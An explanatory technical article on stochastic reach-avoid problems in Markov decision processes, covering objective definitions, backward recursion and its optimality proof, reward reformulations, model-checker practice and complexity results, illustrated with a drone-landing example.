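# Reaching a target before a deadline while avoiding unsafe states: formulation, reinforcement learning and guarantees

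## The problem and its exact statement

In a stochastic reach-avoid problem, a controller must bring a system that moves partly at random into a target set within a fixed number of steps, without entering an unsafe set on the way. Because of the randomness, no controller can guarantee success in general, so the goal is to maximise the probability of success.

A delivery drone has enough battery for 40 more steps of flight and must land on a pad on the other side of a zone of closed airspace. The short route runs along the edge of the zone, where a gust may push the drone into it. The long route stays well clear of the zone, but a headwind there may drain the battery before the drone arrives. Every route carries at least one of these risks, and the best choice depends on the drone's position, the wind and the number of steps left. *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for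 Markov Decision Processes* (Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues, 2014) lists applications with the same structure: detecting aircraft conflicts under random wind, steering a network of cameras when an evader moves unpredictably, and evacuating a building while a hazard spreads.

### States, policies and hitting times

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state $s$ and action $a$, a probability distribution $P(s' \mid s, a)$ over the next state $s'$. This distribution depends only on the current state and action, so the modeller must include everything relevant in the state. For instance, if gusts come in spells, the drone's state must include the current wind strength as well as position and speed.

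A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the state, while a time-dependent policy also depends on the remaining time. The drone needs a time-dependent policy because, from the same spot, it may sensibly take the long route with 30 steps left and the short one with 10. Some papers instead optimise a list of control inputs chosen before the start. One is *Voronoi Partition-based Scenario Reduction for Fast Sampling-based Stochastic Reachability Computation* (2018), which covers sampling methods for linear systems. A drone following such a list cannot react to a gust, so its best success probability is at most the best achievable with a policy that depends on the state.

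Write $G$ for the target set, $B$ for the avoid set and $N$ for the deadline, and let $G$ and $B$ have no state in common. (Many control papers name a safe set instead; $B$ is then everything outside it.) A run of the system produces states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. The hitting time of $G$ is the first step at which the system is in $G$,

$$T_G = \min\{k \ge 0 : s_k \in G\},$$

with $T_G = \infty$ if that never happens, and $T_B$ is the same for $B$. The problem is to find

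$$V_N(s) = \sup_\pi \; P^\pi_s\big(T_G \le N \ \text{ and } \ T_G < T_B\big),$$

the highest reach-avoid probability that any policy achieves from state $s$ with $N$ steps to go. The supremum stands where one might expect a maximum because, with infinitely many actions, policies may come arbitrarily close to the best value without any of them attaining it. With finitely many actions a best policy exists.

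Under this formula, a run that starts in $G$ succeeds at step 0, and a run that starts in $B$ fails immediately. A run that enters neither set also fails, so the drone fails if its battery runs out before it reaches $G$. Events after step $T_G$ do not affect the outcome, and neither do events between steps. A drone that cuts across a corner of the closed zone between two steps therefore counts as safe, so the modeller needs short steps or a margin around $B$.

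A recursion backward from the deadline computes $V_n(s)$, the value of state $s$ with $n$ steps remaining. This value never falls as $n$ grows, because a controller with an extra step can follow its old plan and ignore the extra step.

Sometimes the user wants a set of starting states instead of a number. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, define the reach-avoid set as the states from which some policy succeeds with probability greater than a threshold $p$. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "at least $p$" instead. The two definitions differ only at states where the supremum of the success probability over policies is exactly $p$, and the second includes such a state only if some policy attains the supremum. The minimum-cost paper also solves a different problem, because inside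 its set the policy minimises a cost subject to a constraint on the success probability instead of maximising that probability.

### Three objectives under one name

Three events go by the name "reach-avoid", and they are easy to confuse:

- **First-hitting:** the system enters $G$ at some step up to $N$, and has not entered $B$ before that. This is the event in the formula above.
- **Terminal:** the system is in $G$ at exactly step $N$, and has stayed out of $B$ throughout.
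- **Reach and stay safe:** the system enters $G$ at some step up to $N$, and stays out of $B$ until step $N$, including after its arrival.

Suppose $N = 6$ and the drone touches the pad at step 3, but a gust lifts it off and it spends steps 4 to 6 over open ground. This run succeeds under the first-hitting objective and fails under the terminal one. It also succeeds under the reach-and-stay-safe objective, but it would fail that objective if the drone were in closed airspace at step 5.

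| Run, steps 0 to 6 | First-hitting | Terminal | Reach and stay safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| open, open, open, pad, open, open, open | success | failure | success |
| open, open, open, pad, open, closed, open | success | failure | failure |
| open, open, open, open, open, open, pad | success | success | success |

Every terminal success is also a reach-and-stay-safe success, and every reach-and-stay-safe success is also a first-hitting success. For any policy, the terminal probability is therefore at most the reach-and-stay-safe probability, which is at most the first-hitting probability. A high first-hitting probability does not guarantee anything about where the system will be at the deadline.

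The objectives can also require opposite behaviour. Suppose a drone hovers next to the pad with $N = 3$. Each step it waits, it drifts into closed airspace with probability 0.05. If it lands, it is certain to reach the pad at the next step, but the pad is exposed, and at each further step there the wind blows the drone into closed airspace with probability 0.1. For the first-hitting objective, the drone should land at once, and it succeeds with probability 1. For either of the other objectives, landing at once succeeds with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$, while waiting two steps and landing on the last succeeds with probability $0.95^2 = 0.9025$. A longer deadline also lowers the best terminal probability, from 1 with one step to 0.95 with two and 0.9025 with three, so the monotonicity of $V_n$ holds only for the first-hitting objective.

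The right event depends on the task. A drone that cuts its motors on landing has a first-hitting problem. A spacecraft that must be at a docking point at a scheduled moment has a terminal problem. A drone that drops a parcel and flies on through the same airspace has to keep avoiding $B$ after it has visited $G$.

A problem's name does not reliably show which objective a paper uses, so it is safer to check the formula. The 2018 paper on Voronoi partitions uses the name "stochastic reach-avoid problem" for the terminal objective. Kariotoglou and colleagues describe the aim in their abstract as reaching the target at a given time, but their formal definition accepts reaching it at any step up to the deadline. Other papers are more precise. *SReachTools Kernel Module* (2020), which presents algorithms for a reachability toolbox, separately defines a "terminal-hitting time problem" and a "first-hitting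 time problem", and both allow the target and safe sets to change from step to step. *Model-Free Stochastic Reachability Using Kernel Distribution Embeddings* (2019) calls its best policy maximal "in the terminal sense". In continuous time, Mohajerin Esfahani, Chatterjee and Lygeros (2012) distinguish the problem of reaching the target before the avoid set from the problem of being in the target at the final time.

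All three events coincide when $G$ is absorbing, that is, when the system never leaves $G$ once it is there. A first-hitting problem can therefore be turned into a terminal one by making the target absorbing. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) does this by constructing a second system that follows the original until it reaches the target or leaves the safe set, and then freezes. The probability that the frozen system is in the target *at* step $i$ equals the probability that the original has reached it safely *by* step $i$. This construction doesn't work for the reach-and-stay-safe objective, because freezing the drone on the pad would hide what happens to it afterwards. Instead, the modeller adds one bit to the state to record whether the drone has visited $G$, and requires that the bit be on at step $N$ and that the drone never enter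 $B$.

From here on, "reach-avoid probability" means the first-hitting one unless the text says otherwise.

### Reachability and safety

With $B$ empty, the condition $T_G < T_B$ holds whenever the drone arrives, and what remains is pure reachability: maximise $P(T_G \le N)$.

Pure safety asks the controller to keep the system inside a safe set $S$ for all steps from 0 to $N$. The system stays in $S$ exactly when it does not hit the complement $S^c$ by the deadline, so

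$$P(\text{stay in } S) = 1 - P(T_{S^c} \le N),$$

and maximising safety is the same as minimising the probability of reaching $S^c$. Abate, Prandini and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, work out both sides of this duality. On one side they write safety as a product of indicators, where $1_S(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is in $S$ and 0 otherwise; on the other they write reaching the unsafe set as a maximum:

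$$\prod_{k=0}^{N} 1_S(s_k) \;=\; 1 - \max_{0 \le k \le N} 1_{S^c}(s_k).$$

The product is 1 only if every factor is 1. A single visit to $S^c$ makes the product 0 and the maximum 1.

Safety can be written as a terminal objective by setting $G = S$ and $B = S^c$, as Hoshino and Nakahira do. The terminal objective applies the target requirement only at the final time. The same substitution fails in the first-hitting formula, because any run that starts in $S$ reaches the target at step 0, so the probability is 1 whatever the controller does afterwards.

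### Why the objective is not a sum of rewards

The reach-avoid event has a similar expression in indicators. Hoshino and Nakahira write it as a maximum of products, which in the present notation is

$$1\{T_G \le N,\ T_G < T_B\} \;=\; \max_{0 \le k \le N} \; 1_G(s_k) \prod_{j=0}^{k} 1_{B^c}(s_j).$$

The term for step $k$ is 1 if the drone is on the pad at step $k$ and has stayed outside closed airspace so far. The maximum over $k$ is 1 if this is true for at least one step, so its expectation under a policy is that policy's success probability.

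A second form replaces the maximum by a sum. Haesaert, Babuska and Abate (2014), in *Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem*, use

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N} \Big( \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} 1_{(G \cup B)^c}(s_i) \Big) 1_G(s_k).$$

In the second form, the factors for earlier steps exclude $G$ as well as $B$, so only the first visit to the target can contribute. For the run open, pad, open, pad, the terms inside the maximum are 0, 1, 0, 1, so their maximum is 1 but their sum is 2. The terms of the second form are 0, 1, 0, 0, which sum to 1, so the two forms agree.

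Neither is the kind of objective that most methods for MDPs are designed for. The standard objective is an expected total reward $E[\sum_k r(s_k)]$, in which the reward at each step depends only on the current state (and perhaps the action). In the earlier sum, the term for step $k$ depends on the whole path up to $k$. For example, landing on the pad at step 5 is worth 1 after a clean flight and 0 after a trespass at step 2, although the drone's state on landing is the same in both cases.

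No choice of $r$ can repair this while the drone is free to leave both sets. Take $N = 2$. The run open, pad, closed succeeds and the run open, closed, pad fails, but they visit the same three states, so any sum of state rewards gives them the same total. Letting the reward depend on the step does not help. The run open, open, pad succeeds and the run open, closed, pad fails, which would require $r_1(\text{open}) - r_1(\text{closed}) = 1$. But the runs open, open, closed and open, closed, closed both fail, which would require the same difference to be 0.

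Kariotoglou and colleagues see this as a general limitation of additive costs, since many tasks are more natural to state as sets to reach and sets to avoid. They cite inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward from observed behaviour, as evidence that a suitable reward can be hard to find. For the reach-avoid task itself, the obstacle is narrower, namely that the state does not record whether the run has already succeeded or failed. Making both sets absorbing removes the counterexample, because a path can no longer go from closed airspace to the pad. Hoshino and Nakahira make this change and add the remaining time to the state, which recovers an exact sum of rewards.

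### Two origins

Computer scientists arrived at the same event from the verification of programs and protocols. Their tool was temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Its "until" operator expresses that one condition holds until another becomes true. Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson gave it a deadline and a probability in a logic they published in 1994, which lets an engineer write

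$$P_{\ge p}\big[\, \neg B \;\; U^{\le N} \;\, G \,\big],$$

The bounded until operator expresses the requirement that "with probability at least $p$, the system stays out of $B$ until it enters $G$, within $N$ steps". The event in this requirement is the first-hitting event. A typical use is a communication protocol, where $G$ is the arrival of a reply and $B$ is a fault.

This community used the number to determine whether an already designed system met its specification. Haesaert and colleagues write that classical results in formal verification deal mostly with simple models, usually finite-state systems, and with checking systems rather than choosing policies.

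Control engineers still had to design the controller, and their systems usually had infinitely many states. Abate and colleagues (2008) use a stochastic hybrid system, which combines discrete modes with continuous variables. Their running example is a building with several rooms, at most one of which can be heated at a time. The mode is the room with the active heater, the continuous variables are the room temperatures, and random disturbances act on each temperature. The controller chooses which room to heat so as to keep every temperature within its range until the horizon. Besides the maximum probability of staying safe, they wanted the policy that achieves it, which they call maximally safe, and the set of starting states from which the system can stay safe with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. *Stochastic Reachability for Safety Verification of Cyber Physical Systems* has the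 same product of indicators as its objective and reports an application to anaesthesia with a human in the loop. Koutsoukos and Riley (2008), in *Computational Methods for Verification of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, studied reachability and safety by replacing the hybrid system with a discrete approximation.

*Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (Summers and Lygeros, 2010) extends the 2008 theory from staying safe to reaching one set while avoiding another. It covers both the first-hitting and the terminal objective, with examples from fisheries management and finance. A follow-up, *A stochastic reach-avoid problem with random obstacles*, lets the avoid set change randomly over time. For the drone, the avoid set could then be a drifting thunderstorm rather than a hospital's permanent no-fly zone.

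The two lines have since largely merged. Haesaert and colleagues study the bounded until property and look for the policy that maximises the probability of satisfying it over a continuous state space.

### Probability against the worst case

So far, the wind has been random with a known distribution. An older approach treats a disturbance as an opponent that may do anything within given bounds. The question is then whether the controller can succeed whatever the disturbance does, and the answer is yes or no, as it is for a deterministic system.

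Probabilistic and worst-case analyses can give very different answers. Suppose a hard gust comes with probability 0.01 at each of 20 steps, independently, and only three hard gusts in a row would carry the drone into closed airspace. Such a run can begin at 18 different steps, so the probability of trespass is at most $18 \times 0.01^3$, or 18 in a million. A worst-case analysis that allows a hard gust at every step shows only that the drone can fail. The probabilistic answer is far more useful here, but it depends on the 0.01 figure and on independence, whereas the worst-case answer needs only the bound on gust strength. If gusts come in clusters, the true risk may be many times higher than the calculated one, and the calculation would not show this.

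Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues, in *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, combine the two. Part of the disturbance stays random, and an adversary controls the rest. The objective becomes

$$\sup_{\pi} \, \inf_{\gamma} \; P^{\pi,\gamma}_s\big(T_G \le N \ \text{ and } \ T_G < T_B\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the adversary's strategy: the controller maximises the success probability that the worst opponent leaves it. The authors have in mind other aircraft whose intentions are unclear, attacks on networked systems, and errors in the model that have a known bound but no known distribution. If the adversary's options include whatever the real disturbance does, the resulting number is a lower bound on the true success probability of the chosen policy.

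The value of such a game also depends on who moves first. Ding and colleagues let the adversary see the controller's action before responding. In their introductory example, the controller and the adversary each add a number between −1 and 1 to the next state, so the adversary can cancel the controller's input exactly. This is pessimistic for ordinary wind, which does not react to the drone's control input. However, with this order of play, and under continuity and compactness conditions on the model, the controller has a best policy that needs no randomisation. If both sides had to choose without seeing the other's action, an equilibrium would in general require both to randomise.

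## Computing the best policy by backward recursion

If the system has finitely many states and actions, and known transition probabilities, a short backward recursion gives the best success probability exactly. It starts at the deadline, where no decisions remain, and works backwards one step at a time.

With no steps left, the drone has succeeded if it is on the pad and failed if it is anywhere else, so $V_0(s) = 1$ for $s$ in $G$ and $V_0(s) = 0$ for every other state. With $n \ge 1$ steps left,

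$$V_n(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in G, \\ 0 & \text{if } s \in B, \\ \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{n-1}(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The third line scores each action by the average value of the next state, weighted by probability. Say the drone has 10 steps left, and flying east puts it in one of three cells with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With 9 steps left, the first two cells have values 0.9 and 0.8, and the third has value 0 because it lies in closed airspace. Flying east is then worth $0.63 + 0.16 + 0 = 0.79$. The calculation scores the other actions the same way, keeps the highest score as $V_{10}(s)$, and records the action that achieved it. The recorded actions form a time-dependent policy, which is a table with one entry for each state and each number of steps left.

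If a given policy's action takes the place of the maximum, the same recursion yields the success probability of that policy. Haesaert and colleagues state both versions, and for the proofs they refer to Summers and Lygeros and to Abate and colleagues. They write the recursion for a slightly different function,

$$W_n(s) = \max_a E\big[\, 1_G(s') + 1_{(G \cup B)^c}(s')\, W_{n-1}(s') \,\big], \qquad W_0(s) = 0,$$

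which ignores whether $s$ itself lies in $G$ or $B$ and only counts what happens from the next step on. For states outside both sets, $W_n$ and $V_n$ are equal.

For the terminal objective, the only change is that the maximum also applies to states in $G$ when $n \ge 1$, because a drone on the pad with time left has not yet succeeded.

### Why no policy does better

The recursion uses only the current state and the number of steps left, but the definition of $V_N$ allows any policy, including one whose actions depend on the whole flight so far or are chosen at random. An induction on $n$ shows that neither memory nor randomness can increase the value.

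Let $h$ be the history of a run that has just arrived in state $s$ with $n$ steps left and visited neither $G$ nor $B$ before $s$. We claim that no policy succeeds after $h$ with probability above $V_n(s)$, and that following the recorded actions succeeds with exactly this probability.

For $n = 0$ the run is over, and it has succeeded if and only if $s$ is in $G$. Now assume the claim for $n - 1$. If $s$ is in $G$ or $B$, the outcome is fixed and matches the first two lines of the recursion. Otherwise the policy picks action $a$ with some probability $\pi(a \mid h)$, the system moves to $s'$, and

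$$P^\pi(\text{success} \mid h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; P^\pi(\text{success} \mid h, a, s').$$

By assumption, the last factor is at most $V_{n-1}(s')$. The inner sum is therefore at most $\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a) V_{n-1}(s')$, which is at most $V_n(s)$ for every action $a$. The outer sum is a weighted average of these inner sums, so it is also at most $V_n(s)$. A policy that takes the recorded action at every step turns each inequality into an equality, which proves the claim.

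The argument relies on the Markov property when it uses $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state regardless of $h$. If the modeller has left the wind out of the state, a policy that takes recent gusts into account may do better than the one the recursion computes.

Tel Aviv University's lecture notes *Markovian Policy* give the same backward induction for any sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps, not only for reaching a target. According to course slides from Harvard, a single deterministic policy is best from every state, so the designer need not know where the drone will start. Randomisation becomes necessary only when the problem has an extra constraint, such as a cap on the probability of entering $B$.

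### A gamble worth taking only at the last step

Suppose the drone hovers near the pad and has two actions. Under "cautious", it reaches $G$ with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays where it is. Under "gamble", it reaches $G$ with probability 0.6 and enters $B$ with probability 0.4.

| Steps left | Value of cautious | Value of gamble | $V_n$ | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | gamble |
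| 2 | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.72 | cautious |
| 3 | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.72 = 0.804 | 0.6 | 0.804 | cautious |
| 4 | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.804 = 0.8628 | 0.6 | 0.8628 | cautious |

The gamble has value 0.6 however many steps remain, because it always ends the run. The cautious action has a higher value when more steps remain, because the drone can try again after a failed attempt. It is the better choice when at least two steps remain, so the recursion is $V_n = 0.3 + 0.7\,V_{n-1}$, with solution $V_n = 1 - 0.4 \times 0.7^{\,n-1}$. The best policy is to be cautious until the last step and then gamble.

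A stationary policy cannot do this, because the drone's state is the same at every attempt. With $N = 3$, the alternatives compare as follows.

| Policy | Reaches $G$ | Enters $B$ | Runs out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious twice, then gamble | 0.804 | 0.196 | 0 |
| Always cautious | 0.657 | 0 | 0.343 |
| Always gamble | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Best stationary mixture | 0.675 | 0.182 | 0.142 |

Under the mixture, the drone gambles with the same probability $q$ at every attempt. Each attempt succeeds with probability $0.3 + 0.3q$ and leaves the drone in place with probability $r = 0.7(1-q)$, so the chance of success within three steps is $(0.3 + 0.3q)(1 + r + r^2)$. This chance is largest at $q \approx 0.254$. The drone then enters $B$ almost as often as under the best policy but succeeds far less often, because many of its gambles come while there is still time for a cautious attempt. A controller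 needs the remaining time as an input to do better than this, because no amount of training can improve on the mixture if the drone's position is the only input.

The always-cautious policy fails with probability $0.7^N$ and the best policy fails with probability $0.4 \times 0.7^{\,N-1}$, so the cautious policy fails 1.75 times as often, however long the deadline $N$ is.

The table also shows a limitation of the objective, which counts running out of time and entering closed airspace as equal failures. With one step left, the best policy therefore has the drone take a 40% chance of trespass, because the cautious action would probably fail anyway. The best policy raises the probability of success from 0.657 to 0.804, but it also raises the probability of entering $B$ from 0 to 0.196. If a trespass is much worse than a late arrival, the user needs a different objective or a separate limit on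 the probability of trespass.

The best policy can become more cautious as time runs out. Suppose the drone can take a detour that needs five steps and ends on the pad with probability 0.9 and in closed airspace with probability 0.1. It can instead make a single attempt that succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise strands it harmlessly on a roof. With five or more steps left, the detour is better despite the risk of trespass. With four or fewer, the detour cannot arrive in time, so the best choice is the single attempt, which never enters $B$.

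### An exact sum of rewards

Hoshino and Nakahira turn the objective into an exact sum of rewards by freezing the system once it enters $G$ or $B$ and adding the remaining time to the state. The augmented state is a pair $(n, \tilde s)$, where $\tilde s$ is the state of the frozen system and $n$ falls by 1 at every step. The reward is

$$r(n, \tilde s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n = 0 \text{ and } \tilde s \in G, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

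with no discount. A run that starts with $n = N$ has $n = 0$ at step $N$ and at no other step, so at most one reward in the whole sum differs from zero. The expected total reward of a policy is therefore the probability that the frozen run is in $G$ at step $N$. It remains to show that this happens exactly when the original run succeeds, which takes an argument in each direction.

Suppose the original run succeeds. Then it first enters $G$ at some step $j \le N$, and it was outside both sets at every earlier step. Freezing changes nothing until a run has entered one of the sets, so the frozen run matches the original up to and including step $j$. It then stays in $G$ through step $N$.

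Now suppose the frozen run is in $G$ at step $N$, and let $j$ be the first step at which it is in $G$. It cannot have been in $B$ before step $j$, because it would have stayed there. So it was outside both sets before step $j$, and it matched the original run through step $j$. The original run therefore entered $G$ at step $j \le N$ without first entering $B$, so it succeeded.

The equality holds for each policy separately, so the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest reach-avoid probability. The runs that ruled out a plain sum of rewards now earn the correct amounts. The run (open, closed, pad) becomes (open, closed, closed) and earns 0, while (open, pad, closed) becomes (open, pad, pad) and earns 1.

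Adding the time to the state also lets a stationary policy depend on the time left. In the cautious/gamble example with $N = 3$, the single hovering state becomes three states, one for each number of steps left, and a stationary policy can choose a different action in each. An ordinary learning algorithm, built for stationary policies and sums of rewards, can therefore work on the reach-avoid problem without approximating the objective.

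Software usually ends a run as soon as it enters an absorbing set, which Hoshino and Nakahira regard as natural here. The reward must then be given on entry into $G$, since a run that ends at step 3 never reaches step $N$. The total stays the same, because a run can enter $G$ only once. When the reward is given on entry, the absence of a discount matters, because a discount would make an early arrival worth more than a late one and could change the best policy.

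### Time and memory

For each state and each number of steps left, the recursion goes through every action and every next state. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech give the running time as $O(N \cdot |S|^2 \cdot |A|)$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. But in most physical systems, only a few next states are possible from any state, and the program can skip the rest. The running time is then proportional to $N$ times the number of transitions with positive probability.

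For example, a drone might move on a grid of 100 by 100 cells with 5 wind strengths, 5 actions and 9 possible next states for each action. This model has 50,000 states and 2.25 million transitions, so backward recursion over 40 steps takes 90 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in well under a second. The formula with $|S|^2$ overestimates this number as 500 billion. Trying every policy would be infeasible, because choosing among 5 actions in each of 50,000 states at each of 40 steps gives $5^{2{,}000{,}000}$ deterministic time-dependent policies.

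The values need little memory, since $V_n$ depends only on $V_{n-1}$ and the program can discard everything older. The policy needs more, because the controller uses the best action for each state and each number of steps left. For the drone, this table has 2 million entries. The table compresses well if the best action rarely changes with $n$. In the cautious/gamble example, two entries are enough.

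One run of the recursion also gives the answer for every shorter deadline, as Hahn and Hartmanns (2016) point out in *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking*. They describe the sequence as a cumulative distribution function over the deadline. This description needs care when there are choices to make, because each $V_n$ may belong to a different policy. In the example, $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$ are 0.6, 0.72 and 0.804. The policy that is best for three steps reaches $G$ with probability 0.804 by step 3, but only 0.3 by step 1 and 0.51 by step 2, so no single policy achieves all three values.

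The limit is often a budget. The drone's battery may lose one unit per step in still air and two in a headwind, and the drone must arrive before the battery is empty. The traditional method adds the energy used so far to the state. Hahn and Hartmanns report that this multiplies the number of states by up to the size of the budget and often makes the program run out of memory. Their first algorithm avoids the enlarged model by working through the budget one unit at a time, much as the recursion works through the steps. If every action uses energy, the values for a budget of $b$ units depend only on those for smaller budgets. If some actions use none, several states with the same budget may depend on one another, and the algorithm must iterate at each budget level until the values settle. An action that uses several units becomes a chain of one-unit actions, and fractional amounts become whole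 after multiplication by a common denominator.

In a small model by Hahn and Hartmanns, the best success probability is 0.25 with a budget of 0, 0.4 with a budget of 1, and 1 with no limit. For larger budgets, the best policy retries an action that uses one unit per failure until only one unit is left, then switches to a fallback. This is the same pattern as with the cautious action and the gamble, except that the budget is energy instead of time.

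### When the deadline recedes

$V_n(s)$ never decreases as $n$ grows and never exceeds 1, so it converges to a limit $V_\infty(s)$. This limit is the best probability of reaching $G$ before $B$ with no deadline. For any fixed policy, the probability of success within $n$ steps is at most $V_n(s)$ and tends to the policy's probability of ever succeeding, so no policy can exceed $V_\infty(s)$. For each $n$, some policy achieves $V_n(s)$ within $n$ steps, so policies can come arbitrarily close to the limit.

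Hahn and Hartmanns cite the standard result that, without a deadline, some best policy is deterministic and stationary, meaning that its choices don't depend on the time. In the example, that policy is to always be cautious, and it succeeds with probability 1.

The limit satisfies the equation that results from dropping the subscripts,

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \quad \text{outside } G \text{ and } B,$$

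but solving this equation is not enough to find it. Suppose the drone has only the gamble and a third action, "wait", which leaves it in place with certainty. The equation then reads $V = \max(V, 0.6)$, and every number from 0.6 to 1 solves it. The right answer is the smallest solution, and the recursion finds it because it starts from 0 outside $G$.

A policy derived from the equation can also fail. With $V = 0.6$, waiting and gambling both attain the maximum, so a controller that picks any maximising action may wait forever and never succeed. The recursion with a deadline avoids this problem because it compares actions by $V_{n-1}$, and any action that attains the maximum is optimal.

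Without a deadline, the recursion can go on forever, so a program needs a rule for when to stop. Many programs stop when the values hardly change from one step to the next. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), by Tim Quatmann and Joost-Pieter Katoen, warns that the result can then be far off if the system is slow to reach its target. For example, a drone might wait for a lull that comes with probability $10^{-7}$ at each step. It will eventually succeed with probability 1, but the first step of the recursion changes its value by only $10^{-7}$. A program that stops at changes below $10^{-6}$ would therefore report a success probability of about $10^{-7}$.

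Quatmann and Katoen address this by running a second calculation alongside the first. After $k$ steps, the ordinary recursion gives the probability of having succeeded so far, and the second calculation gives the probability that a run can still reach the target later. Together they bound the true value from both sides, and the program stops when the bounds are close. With a fixed deadline, neither the second calculation nor the stopping test is needed, because the recursion gives $V_N$ after $N$ steps, apart from rounding.

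### How model checkers compute the number

PRISM and Storm are probabilistic model checkers, programs that compute the probability that a random system satisfies a property written in temporal logic. To compute the best reach-avoid probability, the user writes $P_{\max=?}$ instead of $P_{\ge p}$ in front of the bounded until formula.

According to *Sound Value Iteration*, both programs use value iteration, the general name for recursions of this type, by default. Hahn and Hartmanns describe two phases. The program first builds the full list of states and transitions from the user's compact description and makes the goal states absorbing. It then repeats the update $N$ times over the whole list. The number of states often limits the method more than the deadline does, because each variable added to the description multiplies that number.

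When there is a deadline, the program must keep the old values during the second phase until it has computed all the new ones. Suppose a drone in cell $x$ needs two steps to reach the pad, moving first to cell $y$ and then to the pad. If the program overwrites values as it goes and updates $y$ first, $y$ gets the value 1, and $x$ then also gets the value 1 in the same pass. The program would wrongly report that the drone is certain to reach the pad from $x$ within one step. Without a deadline, only the limit matters, so overwriting is harmless, and it even speeds up convergence.

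PRISM can export the best policy along with the computed value. For a query without a bound, the policy gives one action per state. PRISM's manual page *Strategies* explains that for a step-bounded query, the exported policy also includes a memory value. The state numbers in the export then refer to a larger model that combines the original state with this memory. Reading the file as a table of actions for the original states would give the wrong controller.

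Linear programming, the minimisation of a linear function under linear inequalities, offers another route to the same values. The unknowns are all the numbers $V_n(s)$. They are fixed at 1 on $G$, at 0 on $B$, and at 0 outside $G$ for $n = 0$. For every other state, every action and every $n \ge 1$, the program requires

$$V_n(s) \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{n-1}(s'),$$

and it minimises the sum of all the unknowns. By induction, any numbers that satisfy the inequalities are at least as large as the true values. The true values satisfy the inequalities themselves, so they are the minimum. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, compute reach-avoid, reachability and safety probabilities by both routes. For large finite models the recursion is the more practical choice, since linear programming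 does not scale to them, as Hahn and Hartmanns note. The inequalities are still useful in themselves, because any function that satisfies them is an upper bound on what every policy can achieve, even if it is far from the minimum.

### Very long deadlines

The running time grows in proportion to $N$. This is manageable for 40 or even 40,000 steps, but becomes a problem when the steps are short and the mission is long. A year-long mission with one-millisecond steps has about 32 billion steps. For a model with a million transitions, the recursion would then take about a year at a billion multiplications per second.

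Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, and 32 billion takes only 35 binary digits to write. The recursion therefore takes time exponential in the length of $N$. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis noted this in 1987 and also showed that the problem is P-complete when $N$ is at most polynomial in the size of the model, so it can then be solved in polynomial time. Whether another method could also handle very large $N$ quickly remained open for three decades.

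Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* that deciding whether a given action is a best first action is EXPTIME-complete when $N$ is written in binary. The problem is therefore among the hardest that can be solved in exponential time, and no algorithm solves it in polynomial time on all inputs. Their main theorem concerns sums of rewards, but they state the same result for the probability of reaching a target within $N$ steps. The result carries over to reach-avoid problems because reachability is the case with $B$ empty, and making $B$ absorbing turns any reach-avoid problem into a reachability problem.

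The maximum makes the problem difficult. If the policy is fixed and stationary, the system is a Markov chain, and repeated squaring of its transition matrix gives the probabilities for 32 billion steps after about 35 squarings. With choices, each step of the recursion takes maxima of weighted sums, and the best action may change many times as $n$ grows. Balaji and colleagues show that repeating even a small set of such operations can simulate any computation of exponential length. The best policies also have no compact general description that would allow a shortcut, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal, so a policy as simple as "cautious until the last step" is unusual.

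Their proof for reachability uses an action much like the gamble. They had already shown that it is hard to maximise the probability of being in a state $t$ after exactly $H$ steps, and they reduce this problem to reachability. They add a goal and a trap, and change every ordinary action so that it leads to the goal with probability 1/3 and otherwise does what it did before. They also add a new action, which leads from $t$ to the goal or the trap with probability 1/2 each, and from any other state straight to the trap. With one step left in $t$, the new action is best, because 1/2 is more than 1/3. With two or more steps left, ordinary actions reach the goal with probability at least $1 - (2/3)^2 = 5/9$, so the new action is never worth taking. A controller with $H + 1$ steps therefore does best by maximising its chance of being in $t$ when one step remains, which is the original problem.

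The complexity of deciding whether some policy succeeds with probability 1 depends on whether it must reach the target state by step $N$ or be there at step $N$. Balaji and colleagues note that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the policy may reach the state at any point within $N$ steps. It is PSPACE-complete when the policy must be there after exactly $N$ steps, so a polynomial-time algorithm is very unlikely.

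Exact values also become long. In the cautious/gamble example, $V_n$ has exactly $n$ digits after the decimal point, so writing down $V_N$ for a deadline of 32 billion steps would take 32 billion digits. This is one reason an algorithm cannot simply run the exact recursion in little memory. Balaji and colleagues left open how hard it is to decide whether the best expected reward reaches a given threshold. For a reach-avoid problem, this means deciding whether $V_N(s)$ is at least $p$, which an engineer is more likely to ask than whether a certain first action is best.

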